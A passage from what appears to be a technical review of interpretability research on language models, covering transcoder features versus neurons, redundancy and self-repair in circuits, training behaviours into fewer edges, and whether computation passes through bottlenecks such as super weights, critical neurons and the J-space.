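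Neuron features account for most of the agreement between a transcoder's Jacobian and the model's, which Olah proposed as a sign of faithfulness. They are also more reproducible than other features. When the researchers retrained transcoders with about 32,000 features from a different random start, about 7,600 of 8,100 neuron features reappeared, compared with about 2,200 of the other 24,000. With a million features, 10,500 of 11,500 neuron features reappeared, as did about 11,500 others. Most of the other features may therefore be products of a particular training run, though some reproducible features do not correspond to single neurons.

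Ameisen and colleagues found that a model which kept only its most active neurons did much worse than one with transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski got the same result at first, then trained a single linear correction for the output of each reduced MLP block. The corrected model matched the original's predictions better than a model with transcoders did, even though it reconstructed the blocks' outputs less accurately. Some of what transcoders reproduce therefore seems to have little effect on the model's behaviour.

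Transcoders keep an advantage for specific concepts. Shabalin and Piotrowski used 1,500 examples to look for features that detect particular two-word phrases. The best transcoder feature responded to the right phrase in 76% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did. Neurons were about as easy to interpret as transcoder features at strong activations, but harder at ordinary levels. Few transcoder features in early layers match any neuron. A neuron graph therefore contains only parts of the model itself, but it may have no one node that represents a phrase the model recognises.

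## How much redundancy networks contain and how graphs show it

A graph can have several routes from input to output, but it doesn't show how many of them the model could lose and still give the same answer. Researchers use the word "redundancy" for at least three arrangements. A chain can repeat nearly the same feature several times, like the seven Copenhagen features in the per-layer graph. Parallel routes can each be enough to produce the answer. Some parts contribute little to the answer, or even work against it, but make up some of the loss when an experimenter damages another part.

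Counting disjoint paths, which share no nodes other than their endpoints, partly distinguishes these arrangements. A chain of seven copies is one path, and removing any copy breaks it if each gets its input only from the one before. Two parallel routes are two disjoint paths. An attribution graph of the intact model omits features that become active only after damage, so it may show one path where the model has two.

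### AND routes and OR routes

Disjoint paths don't show whether a computation needs all its routes or only one. In the example graph, c receives 2 from a and 3 from b. Suppose c sends 4 to t if its total input reaches a threshold, and otherwise sends nothing. With a threshold of 5, c needs both inputs, like an AND gate. With a threshold of 2, either input is enough, like an OR gate. If a corrupted prompt sets a and b to 0, c sends these amounts to t:

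| Value of a | Value of b | Input to c | AND (threshold 5) | OR (threshold 2) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| clean | clean | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| corrupted | clean | 3 | 0 | 4 |
| clean | corrupted | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| corrupted | corrupted | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, distinguish noising from denoising. Noising inserts corrupted values into the clean run, which tests whether a part is necessary. Denoising restores clean values in the corrupted run, which tests whether a part is sufficient. Noising a or b alone removes the full 4 in the AND case but nothing in the OR case, so both routes look irrelevant there. Denoising either one alone restores the full 4 in the OR case but nothing in the AND case.

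A search that removes edges one after another finds part of an OR gate. ACDC would delete a→c, because c still gets enough from b, and then keep b→c, because nothing else is left. In the opposite order, it would keep a→c. Conmy and colleagues tested this on a tiny transformer with two attention heads, whose outputs x and y it combined as

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y)

The two heads form an OR gate, so the result is 1 if either head outputs 1 and 0 if neither does. None of the three discovery methods tested found both heads. Gradient estimates do no better, because the gradient is zero when both heads output 1. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the corresponding problem for AND gates, where a greedy search by denoising finds at most one of the gate's two inputs.

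*Navigating by Old Maps* (2026) therefore recommends using both noising and denoising. Inputs that matter only under noising belong to an AND gate, and inputs that matter only under denoising belong to an OR gate. If inputs matter under both, their effects add up, as in the original example graph. An attribution graph alone can't distinguish these cases. It would have edges of 2 and 3 into c under either threshold, because edges measure the input c receives, not its threshold.

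Both versions of c have the same two disjoint paths from s, so by Menger's theorem, it takes two removals to disconnect c from s. Stopping c from activating also takes two removals in the OR case, but only one in the AND case. The number of disjoint paths is therefore an upper limit on how many removals it takes to stop a computation, and that many are needed only if each path can sustain the computation on its own.

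In denoising, if the prompts differ only at s, restoring every node in a node cut always restores the output, because nodes beyond the cut receive information about the prompt only through it. In the original example graph, restoring a and c brings t back to 5 even though b is still corrupted. A successful denoising experiment can therefore miss everything before the cut. In an invented example from Heimersheim and Nanda, a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize" using a head that copies "Nobel" one position forward and a neuron that combines the two words. Restoring the neuron alone restores the answer, although the model also needs the head.

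Components are rarely all-or-nothing, so how redundant they look depends on what is measured. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines models that have to choose between what an image shows and what they learned in training. In Qwen-VL 7B, 21 heads promote one of the answers. In 85.5% of the examples where removing all 21 changed the model's choice, removing no single head was enough to change it, so by this measure the heads look like an OR gate. But across the models tested, removing one head still reduced the answer's lead by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so the heads' contributions add up, and the remaining heads are usually enough to keep the answer ahead. In PaliGemma 3B, no single head was enough in only 35.3% of such examples, and one head had 60.3% of the group's effect.

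### Two routes to 36 + 59

Parallel routes are not necessarily redundant. Lindsey and colleagues describe how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 using one route for the last digit and another for the rough size of the answer. On the first route, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a "lookup" feature for that pair of digits, which activates a feature for sums ending in 5. On the second, features for numbers near 36 and near 60 lead to a feature for sums near 92, and the two routes together promote 95.

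The lookup features are necessary because a feature that adds up its inputs and applies a threshold cannot recognise a sum directly. Ameisen and colleagues point out that if such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, it must also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4. The two pairs of problems contain the same numbers, so the feature's total input over each pair is the same. If its input is above zero for both problems in the first pair, it can't be below zero for both in the second. The model therefore needs a step between reading the two numbers and representing their sum.

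To test the routes, the researchers reversed groups of features, as in the acronym experiment. Suppressing the feature for a number ending in 6 weakened the whole last-digit route but left the rough-size route mostly intact. The model then confidently answered 98, keeping the tens digit but changing the last digit. Adding the remaining 9 to itself would explain the 8, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the same explanation fails for the feature for a number ending in 9. Suppressing that feature gave 91, although 6 + 6 ends in 2. Suppressing the rough-size features did not affect the last-digit route.

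These results show that the routes are largely separate and that each supplies something the other lacks. Haiku needs both to get the exact answer, so they work like an AND gate even though the graph has parallel paths. Because the researchers reversed the features instead of only removing them, the experiments don't show exactly what Haiku would answer if one route were missing.

The lookup feature also supplies the last digit in text that doesn't look like an addition problem. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, Haiku predicts the year 1995, which is 36 years after 1959, and the lookup feature for 6 and 9 is active. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced it with the feature for 9 and 9, the prediction became 1998.

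Other parallel calculations overlap. Goodfire's *a geometric calculator* describes an addition module that computes the remainder of a sum after division by several numbers at once. For 6 + 8, the remainders are 0 for division by 2, 4 for division by 5 and 4 for division by 10. The remainder for 10 determines the other two and can also be worked out from them, so a model that lost the calculation for 10 could in principle recover its result. Testing whether later layers can do this requires an ablation experiment.

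Haiku's graph for the Dallas prompt contains a more likely case of spare capacity, a shortcut that links Dallas to Austin more directly than the route through Texas does. But replacing the Texas features with California features, which redirected Gemma 2 2B, also changed Haiku's answer from Austin to Sacramento, so the shortcut was too weak to preserve the original answer. Ameisen and colleagues argue that necessity is too strict a test when several mechanisms cooperate, because a mechanism can contribute to an answer even if the model would produce the same answer without it.

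### Backup heads and self-repair

In 2022, Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit. This was the first known case of self-repair, in which the rest of a model compensates for a missing part. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect again and found that removing the three name mover heads lowered the correct name's lead, originally 2.57 logits, by only 0.28. Removing eight known backups as well lowered the lead by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of removing each head alone.

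In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation after removing whole attention layers and named it the Hydra effect. According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the model made up for about 70% of the lost contribution. *Copy Suppression* (2023) offered an explanation that involves no spare route. Two heads in GPT-2 small normally lower the score of a name the model is already about to predict. If the name movers stop promoting "Mary", these heads have less to suppress, so the score of "Mary" partly recovers. The two heads accounted for 39% of the self-repair in the indirect-object task.

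Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the effect in ordinary text and in several families of models. They defined it as

self-repair = change in logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit, but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Many heads in later layers showed some self-repair on average, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from token to token. Removing a head sometimes improved the prediction.

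Normalisation caused part of the repair. Removing a head often makes the residual stream smaller, so the model divides it by a smaller number and the remaining values grow. Suppose the right token's logit is 15, a head contributes 0.5 of it, and removing the head makes the remaining values 2% larger. The new logit is 14.5 × 1.02 = 14.79, so it falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, although no other component has changed what it does. Rushing and Nanda estimated that this mechanism might account for about 30% of the repair. They also found sparse sets of neurons that normally erase some of what earlier components write, and erase less when those components are removed. They concluded that self-repair probably has no single explanation.

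Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that it mostly does. They asked four language models whether statements were true or false. In each model, they identified one or two neurons, the core, that accounted for slightly more than half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the core's signal in steps instead of only removing it. Let λ be 1 when the signal is normal, 0 when it carries no information about the answer, and −1 when it indicates the opposite answer. They described the contribution of a later part of the model by a straight line:

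contribution = own + γλ

Here "own" is the part's contribution when λ is 0, and γ measures how the part responds to the core. If own is 1 and γ is −3, the part contributes −2 in the intact model and 1 when the core's signal is removed. An experimenter would see a gain of 3 and might call the part a backup, although it followed the same rule throughout. A true backup's contribution would stay constant until the signal had fallen far enough, and then the backup would switch on.

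Of the 81 neurons and other directions that the core could affect, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero. Fifty-two of those had negative slopes, making them counterweights, and 16 supported the core. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the contributions at values in between fairly well. In GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, seven of the ten testable heads followed the rule, and all seven were counterweights. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation checked.

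This is good evidence that much of what looks like a backup is already active in the intact model. The proportions may not be typical, because Ahmad and colleagues selected parts whose weights promote or suppress words for truth and falsehood. The other three heads could also involve different mechanisms. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) divides repair into released suppression, normalisation and changes in all remaining components. Removing ten heads from GPT-2 XL produced 0.97 logits of repair, of which the remaining components supplied 0.51. Those components could include both true backups and counterweights outside the known suppression heads.

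The distinction affects what a graph can show. A counterweight is active in the intact model, so a signed graph can include it as a path that works against the answer. A completely dormant backup has no effect to measure until something else fails. Gong and colleagues therefore remove a chosen set of heads first and measure how much more each other head then matters:

score of a head = effect of removing it after the chosen set − effect of removing it alone

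In the OR version of c, removing b alone has no effect, but removing it after a has an effect of 4, so its score is 4. An irrelevant node scores 0 because removing it has no effect in either case. In ranking the eight known backups in GPT-2 small, the method scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best method that examines heads in the intact model scored 0.67. When the researchers removed other sets of three heads that caused similar damage when removed, the ranking score fell to about 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed and not just on how much damage this causes. However, the researcher has to choose which heads to remove first, and a different set may have different backups.

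### Different circuits for the same copying task

If many edges can substitute for one another, a search should find different circuits that work equally well. Bayat Makou and colleagues tested this with a copying task. Each prompt contains five words, a target word and ten other words, then repeats the first five, and the model has to predict the target. They ran the ACDC search on five Pythia models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. For each model, they did three runs with words from each of four frequency ranges and three with a mixture, which produced 75 circuits.

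Two circuits for the same frequency range had different edges, with an average overlap of 0.79 in the smallest model and only 0.38 in the largest. But a circuit's accuracy hardly changed when the researchers tested it on the words from another run in the same range. Edges that the search found for only one type of input also helped almost as much with the other types. Adding them to the edges found for all five types raised the largest model's accuracy by 0.76 on their own type and by 0.73 on the others.

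Some edges were much harder to replace than others. In models above 70 million parameters, edges found for at least three of the five types of input alone recovered at least 99% of circuit performance. Edges found for all five recovered 71% in the smallest model but only 14% in the largest. The largest model therefore seems to need many edges beyond those found for all five, but not always the same ones. Circuits made only of edges found for just one type of input had an accuracy of zero.

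These results depend on testing only the edges in the circuit, rather than every outgoing edge of its nodes. Suppose a circuit contains every edge of the example graph except a→t, and the evaluation sets missing edges to zero. Testing only the circuit's edges gives t a value of 4. Keeping all outgoing edges of a restores a→t and returns t to 5. This more lenient test raised the accuracy of the strict core by 22 percentage points in the smallest Pythia model and by 85 in the largest, which would hide that the core is incomplete.

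Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the circuits perform the same computation. When they swapped internal activity between inputs with words of different frequencies, the output followed the inserted activity at least 94% of the time in models above 70 million parameters. As a check, they trained small transformers to use two different rules depending on a cue, and their tests detected the difference. In the largest model, circuits found with rarer words were right on 92% of inputs with common words, but circuits found with common words were right on only 72% of inputs with rarer ones. This asymmetry fits their conclusion less well, and they attribute it to the larger size of the rare-word circuits.

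Mahale, by contrast, found that one circuit's success on a prompt barely predicted another's. Several differences between the studies could explain this. Bayat Makou and colleagues used one discovery method and chose thresholds that gave working circuits, whereas Mahale combined thousands of settings and included many circuits too small to do the task. Copying a repeated sequence may also rely on a more uniform mechanism than identifying an indirect object.

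The discovery method also affects whether differences between circuits are evidence of redundancy. When Bayat Makou and colleagues used integrated gradients to select circuits the same size as ACDC's, the circuits recovered at most 15% of the original accuracy in the four larger models. Integrated gradients ranks edges separately and can choose sets that don't connect. Two circuits that failed this way could differ even if the model had no redundancy.

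The studies also conflict less than their conclusions suggest. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78% to 93% of examples. This is about what chance would produce, because the circuits were right about 88% to 96% of the time. Two circuits that are each right 88% of the time and make unrelated mistakes would match on 0.88² + 0.12² = 79% of examples, and at 96% they would match on about 92%. Mahale's largest circuits also matched about as often as chance would produce. Both sets of results are compatible with circuits that share a main mechanism but fail on different inputs.

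### Training a behaviour into fewer edges

Instead of searching for the smallest circuit in a fixed model, researchers can train the model to need fewer edges. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, does this for one behaviour at a time. Each round has four steps:

1. Rank the remaining edges with integrated gradients.
2. Cut the lowest-ranked 30%, replacing their values with those from a corrupted prompt.
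3. Train a small set of added weights so that the model's output through the remaining edges matches the original model's.
4. Accept the cut if accuracy stays within 5 percentage points and prediction of ordinary text worsens by no more than 5%. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.

Across four tasks and eight models, the trained circuits were smaller than those found by integrated gradients in the unchanged model in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same procedure without training gave circuits 7.4 times as large, so training accounted for most of the reduction. In the other two cases the trained circuit was larger, for example 453 edges instead of 240 for subject–verb agreement in GPT-2.

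Senthil Kumar then removed each circuit and left every other edge intact. The table gives the median accuracy after removing a circuit and after removing an equal number of random edges.

| Task | Nothing removed | Circuit removed | Random edges removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.98 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 0.74 | 0.22 | 0.62 |
| Repeated sequences | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.96 |
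| Python documentation | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.97 |

Accuracy on indirect objects fell almost to the 0.50 expected from guessing, so the rest of the model could not take over. This alone doesn't show that training removed redundancy, because deleting Bayat Makou and colleagues' circuits from ordinary Pythia models also reduced accuracy to zero or almost zero. Removing single edges is more informative. An edge counted as necessary if removing it lowered accuracy by at least 5 percentage points. Every edge was necessary in the median trained circuit with at most eight edges, compared with none in the median circuit of matching accuracy from an unchanged model. Most edges in the larger trained circuits were not necessary, so training left many edges that were weak or replaceable.

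Nineteen of the circuits had at most 13 edges, few enough to check for redundant edges by testing every subset. In 11 of them, no smaller subset did the task within the permitted loss of accuracy. In the worst of the other eight, the procedure had kept 12 edges when 3 were enough. On the indirect-object identification task in GPT-2, the trained circuit kept all three main name-mover heads but dropped three of the eight known backup heads.

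Condensation seems to concentrate a behaviour in existing routes more than it creates new ones. In the median case, every edge of the trained circuit also appeared in the circuit found in the unchanged model, and the trained circuit gave the original model's answer on 96.5% of test examples. But the count includes only edges between components, so it leaves out any extra computation that a component does internally after training. A small circuit in the trained model also does not show that the original lacked alternative routes. Condensation also raised perplexity, a standard measure of prediction error, by a median of 9% on a separate collection of ordinary text.

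In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained language models with most weights fixed at zero from the start, so each neuron had only a few connections. They then pruned the models to find the parts responsible for simple tasks, which produced circuits small enough to follow connection by connection. Sparser weights made the circuits easier to understand but the models less capable. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers struggled to keep models understandable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights.

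Condensation simplifies one behaviour in an existing model, whereas weight sparsity limits the connections available for every behaviour. Neither rules out redundancy, because two separate routes can each have very few edges. Researchers still have to remove each route alone and then both together to find out whether either is enough on its own.

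## Whether computation passes through bottlenecks

A node is not a bottleneck, however active it is, if the model can reach the same answer by a route that avoids it. Researchers have reported bottlenecks ranging from a single weight to a store that holds a few ideas at a time. They use the word in different senses, which require different evidence. The graph sense is the easiest to define exactly.

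### Nodes that lie on every path

In an unpruned graph with one output, a node is a bottleneck, meaning that every path passes through it, exactly when its influence is 1. Influence is the probability that a random walk backwards from t visits the node. If some paths avoid the node, the walk sometimes takes one of them, so the node's influence is 1 minus the combined strength of those paths.

In the example graph, c's shortfall is 0.20, which is the strength of the path s→a→t. Deleting the edge from a to t raises c's influence to 1.

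A similar test works for paths that start at a particular node. B(x→y) is the influence of x on y. A path from x to t can cross v only once, so the total strength of the paths through v is B(x→v) × B(v→t). If this product equals B(x→t), every path from x to t crosses v. For paths from b through c, the product is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, which is all of b's influence on t. For paths from a through c, it is 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32, out of a total influence of 0.52. Node c is a bottleneck for b but not for a, so calling a node a bottleneck requires specifying where the paths begin.

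Residual connections make bottleneck nodes rare inside a transformer. In the component graph of GPT-2 small, the embeddings have a direct edge to the output that skips all 144 heads and 12 MLP blocks. Unless that edge has zero weight, no head or MLP block can have an influence of exactly 1. If we treat the heads of each layer as one block, GPT-2 small has 24 blocks in sequence, and a path at a single token position can go through or skip each one. That gives 2²⁴ paths, or about 16.8 million, and half of them skip any given block.

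Most of these paths are probably very weak, but the exact test ignores strength, so a node fails even if the only path that avoids it has a strength of 0.001. Reporting how far the node's influence falls short of 1 is more informative.

Only attention heads move information between positions. A head would be a bottleneck node for an earlier word if it alone carried everything about that word to the final position. GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit instead has three main name mover heads, and when researchers remove them, backup heads partly compensate.

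### The middle step of two-hop questions

Two-hop questions are a natural place to look for a bottleneck because the answer seems to depend on a fact that the question doesn't mention, such as Texas when the question asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's graph for that question, Lindsey and colleagues found both a path through Texas features and a shortcut that bypasses them, so the Texas features are not on every path from Dallas to Austin.

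Another branch starts at the word "capital" and leads to features for naming a capital. When the researchers suppressed the "capital" features, this branch weakened but the Texas features hardly changed. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened but the "capital" branch hardly changed, and the model named the capitals of other states. The Texas step helps determine which state's capital the model names, but not whether it names a capital.

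Haiku's switch to "Sacramento" when the researchers replaced Texas with California doesn't show that the two-step route is the only one. Suppose the two-step route adds 4 to the logit of "Austin" and the shortcut adds 1. After the swap, the two-step route adds 4 to "Sacramento" and the shortcut still adds 1 to "Austin", so Haiku answers "Sacramento".

In *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026) checked how often the middle step appears. They wrote 100 two-hop questions about capitals, half with a US state as the middle step and half with a country, and built graphs for Gemma 2 2B with per-layer transcoders. A node threshold of 0.4 left about 40 to 80 nodes in each graph. GPT-5 mini described each feature from five texts that activate it and the tokens it promotes or suppresses most. It then grouped the 50 most influential features, assigned the rest to those groups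 or to new ones, and merged or dropped groups where necessary. Annotating a graph this way cost about five cents, whereas doing it by hand can take a researcher one or two hours.

The pipeline found a group for the middle step in 97 of the 100 graphs. The researchers inspected the other three and found that two contained features for that step that the pipeline had missed, and one contained none. Setting a group's features to zero lowered the probability of the right answer, and doubling them raised it, including on questions that Gemma had got wrong.

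This is good evidence that Gemma regularly uses a middle step, but not that the step is a bottleneck. Heavy pruning can remove the weaker paths around a node, so a graph with 40 nodes may be missing them. A better test would delete the Texas features from the unpruned graph and calculate how much of Dallas's influence on Austin remained. GPT-5 mini also had the question as input when it formed the groups, which may have made it more likely to form one for Texas. However, in a separate comparison, its groups did about as well as human groups, or better. A language model picking the one feature out of ten that matched a group's description was right 81% of the time for groups that GPT-5 mini had formed from the 50 most influential features, and 67% of the time for human groups.

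In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues tried to change the middle step in how newer Claude models answer two-hop questions by swapping one word's J-space direction for another's. When they swapped "spider" for "ant" and asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, the model answered 6 instead of 8. Across 50 two-hop questions, such swaps produced the intended answer in 54% of trials with Haiku 4.5 and 70% with Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The failures could mean that the model had another route to the answer, or that the directions captured only part of the middle step.

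Neel Nanda, who leads language model interpretability at Google DeepMind, considered a simpler explanation in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026). Asked for the capital of the country that makes champagne, a model might combine a general association with France and a general direction for capital cities, reaching "Paris" without a separate step for the country. If so, swapping the answer's direction should work at least as well as swapping the country's. In Claude's middle layers, however, swapping the direction for the intermediate step worked better.

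Nanda repeated the experiment with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia on Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model, and found that swapping the answer always worked better. He suspects that the questions were too easy. Whatever the reason, the result doesn't support the existence of a separate middle step, let alone one that acts as a bottleneck.

### The vector behind the output

One bottleneck is certain. A transformer calculates all its logits from the residual stream at the final position after the last layer, so everything that affects the next token has to pass through this one vector. Each token in the vocabulary has its own vector in the unembedding matrix, and its logit is

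logit of token v = w(v) · h

where h is the final vector and w(v) is the token's vector. GPT-2 small has 768 numbers in h and 50,257 tokens. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) explains that a model with far more tokens than dimensions cannot produce every possible set of next-token probabilities, a limit known as the softmax bottleneck.

For example, the limit rules out some predictions in a model with two dimensions and four tokens whose vectors point north, east, south and west. If h points north, the north token has the highest logit and the south token has the lowest. Turning h can make any token the most likely, but it can never make north and south the two most likely. The model therefore cannot predict that the next token is almost certainly one of those two, with equal chances.

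The limit is weaker than the gap between 768 and 50,257 suggests. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) proves that two dimensions are enough to rank the right token first and give it the right probability, to any desired precision, for a vocabulary of any size. If the tokens' vectors are placed around a circle, pointing h at one of them makes that token the most likely, and lengthening h raises its probability from an equal share to almost 1. The only difficulty is getting the other tokens' probabilities right as well.

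The softmax bottleneck doesn't seem to be very restrictive on real text. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models' predictions with how often each token followed a given context in the training data. To isolate the bottleneck, it fits these frequencies using vectors of 2,560 numbers, the width of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, but lets the vectors take any values. This fit came far closer to the real frequencies than even the largest trained models did. Most of the models' errors must therefore arise before the final vector, or from how the models learned.

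The unembedding may be a more serious bottleneck during training. According to *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi found that it also compresses the training signal. Each prediction produces one correction for every token in the vocabulary, but the layers below the unembedding receive only as many numbers as h has dimensions. This limits how the model learns but doesn't restrict what information a trained model can pass to its output.

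### Weights and neurons that a model cannot lose

Ablation can show that a part is indispensable even if many paths avoid it. In the most extreme cases, the part is a single weight. Mengxia Yu and colleagues found that removing one such weight could raise a language model's perplexity by orders of magnitude, and they named these weights super weights. In *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026) set the weights that Yu's team had identified to zero in five models and measured accuracy on ARC-Easy, a set of science questions on which guessing gives about 25%.

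| Model | Weights removed | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 1B | 2 | 13.09 | 47,951 | 60.6% | 27.0% |
| OLMo 7B | 2 | 9.59 | 42,024 | 73.3% | 60.5% |
| Phi-3-mini | 6 | 9.48 | 3,543 | 81.9% | 34.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 1 | 8.08 | infinite | 80.3% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3 8B | 3 | 7.44 | infinite | 80.8% | 25.1% |

OLMo 7B's perplexity rose more than 4,000-fold, but the model answered 60.5% of the multiple-choice questions correctly. If all its information about a question had to pass through those two weights, accuracy would have fallen to about 25%.

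The weights probably do not carry much information about the prompt. In OLMo 1B, the same nine weights produced the largest spikes in activity on all 1,000 texts that Subramanian and colleagues tried, and earlier researchers had found that such very large activations stay constant whatever the input. A constant signal gives later layers no information about the prompt. Removing it can still do great harm because those layers then receive values unlike any in training, an effect Li and Janson call spoofing. Fixing the signal at its usual value would separate this harm from any caused by losing information about the prompt.

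Subramanian and colleagues removed the two largest weights from the MLP blocks' output matrices in five other models, and performance did not change. They conclude that super weights are not universal. However, they chose the weights by size, while Yu's team had looked for the source of unusually large activations. A weight can therefore be large without being critical, but the five models may have critical weights elsewhere.

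Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched for small groups of critical neurons in 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Their definition of "neuron" includes the outputs of an MLP block's second matrix, where they found most of the critical ones. They added random noise to a prompt's embeddings 100 times and ranked neurons by how much their activity changed. They then set the highest-ranked neurons to zero, one after another, until perplexity rose at least tenfold.

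This took between 3 and 45 neurons. In Qwen 2.5 72B, which has over a billion neurons by the paper's count, removing three was enough to raise perplexity from about 10 to 22,400. (The paper's abstract gives a rise of up to 20 orders of magnitude for a model of this size, but its table reports that figure for Gemma 7B.) Removing up to 1,000 random neurons, or the 1,000 most active ones, did much less damage in the three largest models tested.

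For two models with four critical neurons each, Qin and colleagues tested every subset. These are the results for Llama 3.2 1B:

| Critical neurons removed | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| None | 17.9 |
| Any one | 18.1 to 18.5 |
| Any two | 19.0 to 19.7 |
| Any three | 22.7 to 24.9 |
| All four | 1,585,571 |

Qin and colleagues describe the neurons as cooperating, since the model fails only when all four are missing. The neurons are also redundant, because any one of them is enough to keep the model working, as in an OR gate with four inputs. No single neuron is a bottleneck, and removing them one at a time would not have revealed their importance.

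### The J-space as a limited store

Gurnee and colleagues' J-space is the best candidate for a bottleneck in the sense of a store that holds few items. They find its directions with a tool they call the Jacobian lens. For each layer, it calculates the matrix

J = E[∂h(final) / ∂h(layer)]

which describes how a small change in the residual stream at that layer alters the stream after the last layer, at the same position or a later one. The average E covers many positions in 1,000 prompts. Multiplying J by the unembedding gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

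Averaging over prompts separates a direction's general tendency to make a word more likely from effects that depend on the context. Suppose a small step in one direction raises the logit of "orange" by 3 in one prompt and lowers it by 3 in another. The average effect is 0, so the lens does not pick up this direction. It does pick up a direction that raises the logit by 1 in both prompts, because the average effect is then 1.

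Enough of these directions combined could reproduce almost any vector, so the J-space is small only because Gurnee and colleagues limit each combination to k directions. They call the choice of k "somewhat arbitrary" and use 10 when suppressing the J-space, 16 when splitting up the representations of concepts, and 25 for the middle steps of two-hop questions.

The estimate of about 25 active directions comes from adding directions to a reconstruction of the residual stream until the next one improved it no more than a random direction would, so it doesn't depend on choosing k in advance. Even with that many, the J-space directions accounted for at most 10% more of the variation in activity than the same number of random directions did.

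The number of active directions is an uncertain measure of capacity. In the external commentary, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues point out that the lens can only find concepts that correspond to a single token. It would miss many others, so the store could hold more than 25 items. The count could also be too high, because the vocabulary contains several tokens with the same meaning, such as "Dog" and "DOG".

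At most about six words from a list are detectable at once if the words are unrelated. But when all 80 words in a list belonged to one category, nearly all of them were detectable after the model had read only a few. The model was presumably representing the category, which activates the directions for its members. When the list changed from animals to colours, the animal words mostly stopped being detectable after a single colour. These results fit a store with room for a few ideas better than one with 25 separate slots.

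When Gurnee and colleagues suppressed the J-space, they spared directions for words the model was about to say, so that they would not simply block its answer. Suppression hurt performance on several of their 14 tasks besides two-hop questions. The model did much worse than the smaller Haiku 4.5 on analogies, translation, summaries, sonnets and decoding a simple cipher. It could still judge grammar, find the odd one out and extract answers from a passage, among other tasks. Suppression hurt performance on mathematics problems less when the model could write out its working, presumably because the text then held the intermediate results.

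The same piece of information can pass through the J-space for one task and around it for another. Given a passage in Spanish, the model had to name the language, name a famous author who wrote in it, continue the passage, or say whether it switched languages partway through. The researchers swapped the directions for "Spanish" and "French". The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as the author, but it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still noticed a French sentence inserted into the text. Information about the language must therefore have another route when the model continues the passage.

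Gurnee and colleagues came close to testing the J-space as a cut on two-hop questions. They represented each middle step by the average activity on prompts that imply it, then split this vector into a J-space part and a remainder. The J-space part accounted for only about 10% to 15% of the vector's variance. The table shows how often swapping one middle step for another changed the answer to match, across 90 questions.

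| What the researchers exchanged | New answer |
|---|---|
| J-space part | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space directions for the middle step held at their original values | 6% |

Most of the remainder's effect on the answer disappeared when the J-space could not change, so that part of the effect must have passed through the J-space. Little seems to bypass the J-space on these questions. But the result depends on how the vector is split, because a larger k would put more of it in the J-space part and less in the remainder.

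Dehaene and Naccache, whose theory of the human mind inspired the experiments, see a real likeness between the J-space and the brain's workspace, because the J-space is selective and holds few coherent ideas. In their theory, the brain's workspace is a bottleneck that can attend to only one representation at a time, so two demanding tasks interfere with each other. Sonnet 4.5 shows some interference too. It performed worse when holding a concept in mind while doing arithmetic. Dehaene and Naccache call the effect moderate and think it is still unclear whether the model's limits resemble human ones.

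Dehaene and Naccache also looked for all-or-nothing entry, which they consider a signature of the human workspace. After they raised this in a first draft, Gurnee and colleagues added an experiment that blended the embeddings of two country names in varying proportions. In early layers, the model's activity changed gradually with the blend. From a little over a third of the way through the network, it switched sharply from one country to the other. This answers part of the objection, but Dehaene and Naccache say the competition for entry still needs a fuller demonstration.

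The two workspaces differ more clearly in structure. Their theory assigns the brain's workspace to particular neurons with long connections, while the J-space consists of directions spread over the same units that carry everything else. The brain also uses loops to maintain what is in its workspace, and a transformer has no such loops within a single prediction.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that in some parts of the network about a hundred times as many components connect to J-space patterns as to ordinary ones. This makes the J-space a hub but not necessarily a bottleneck, because there can be paths around a hub. In the example graph, nodes a and c each have three edges, and neither is a bottleneck node.

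### How to test for a bottleneck

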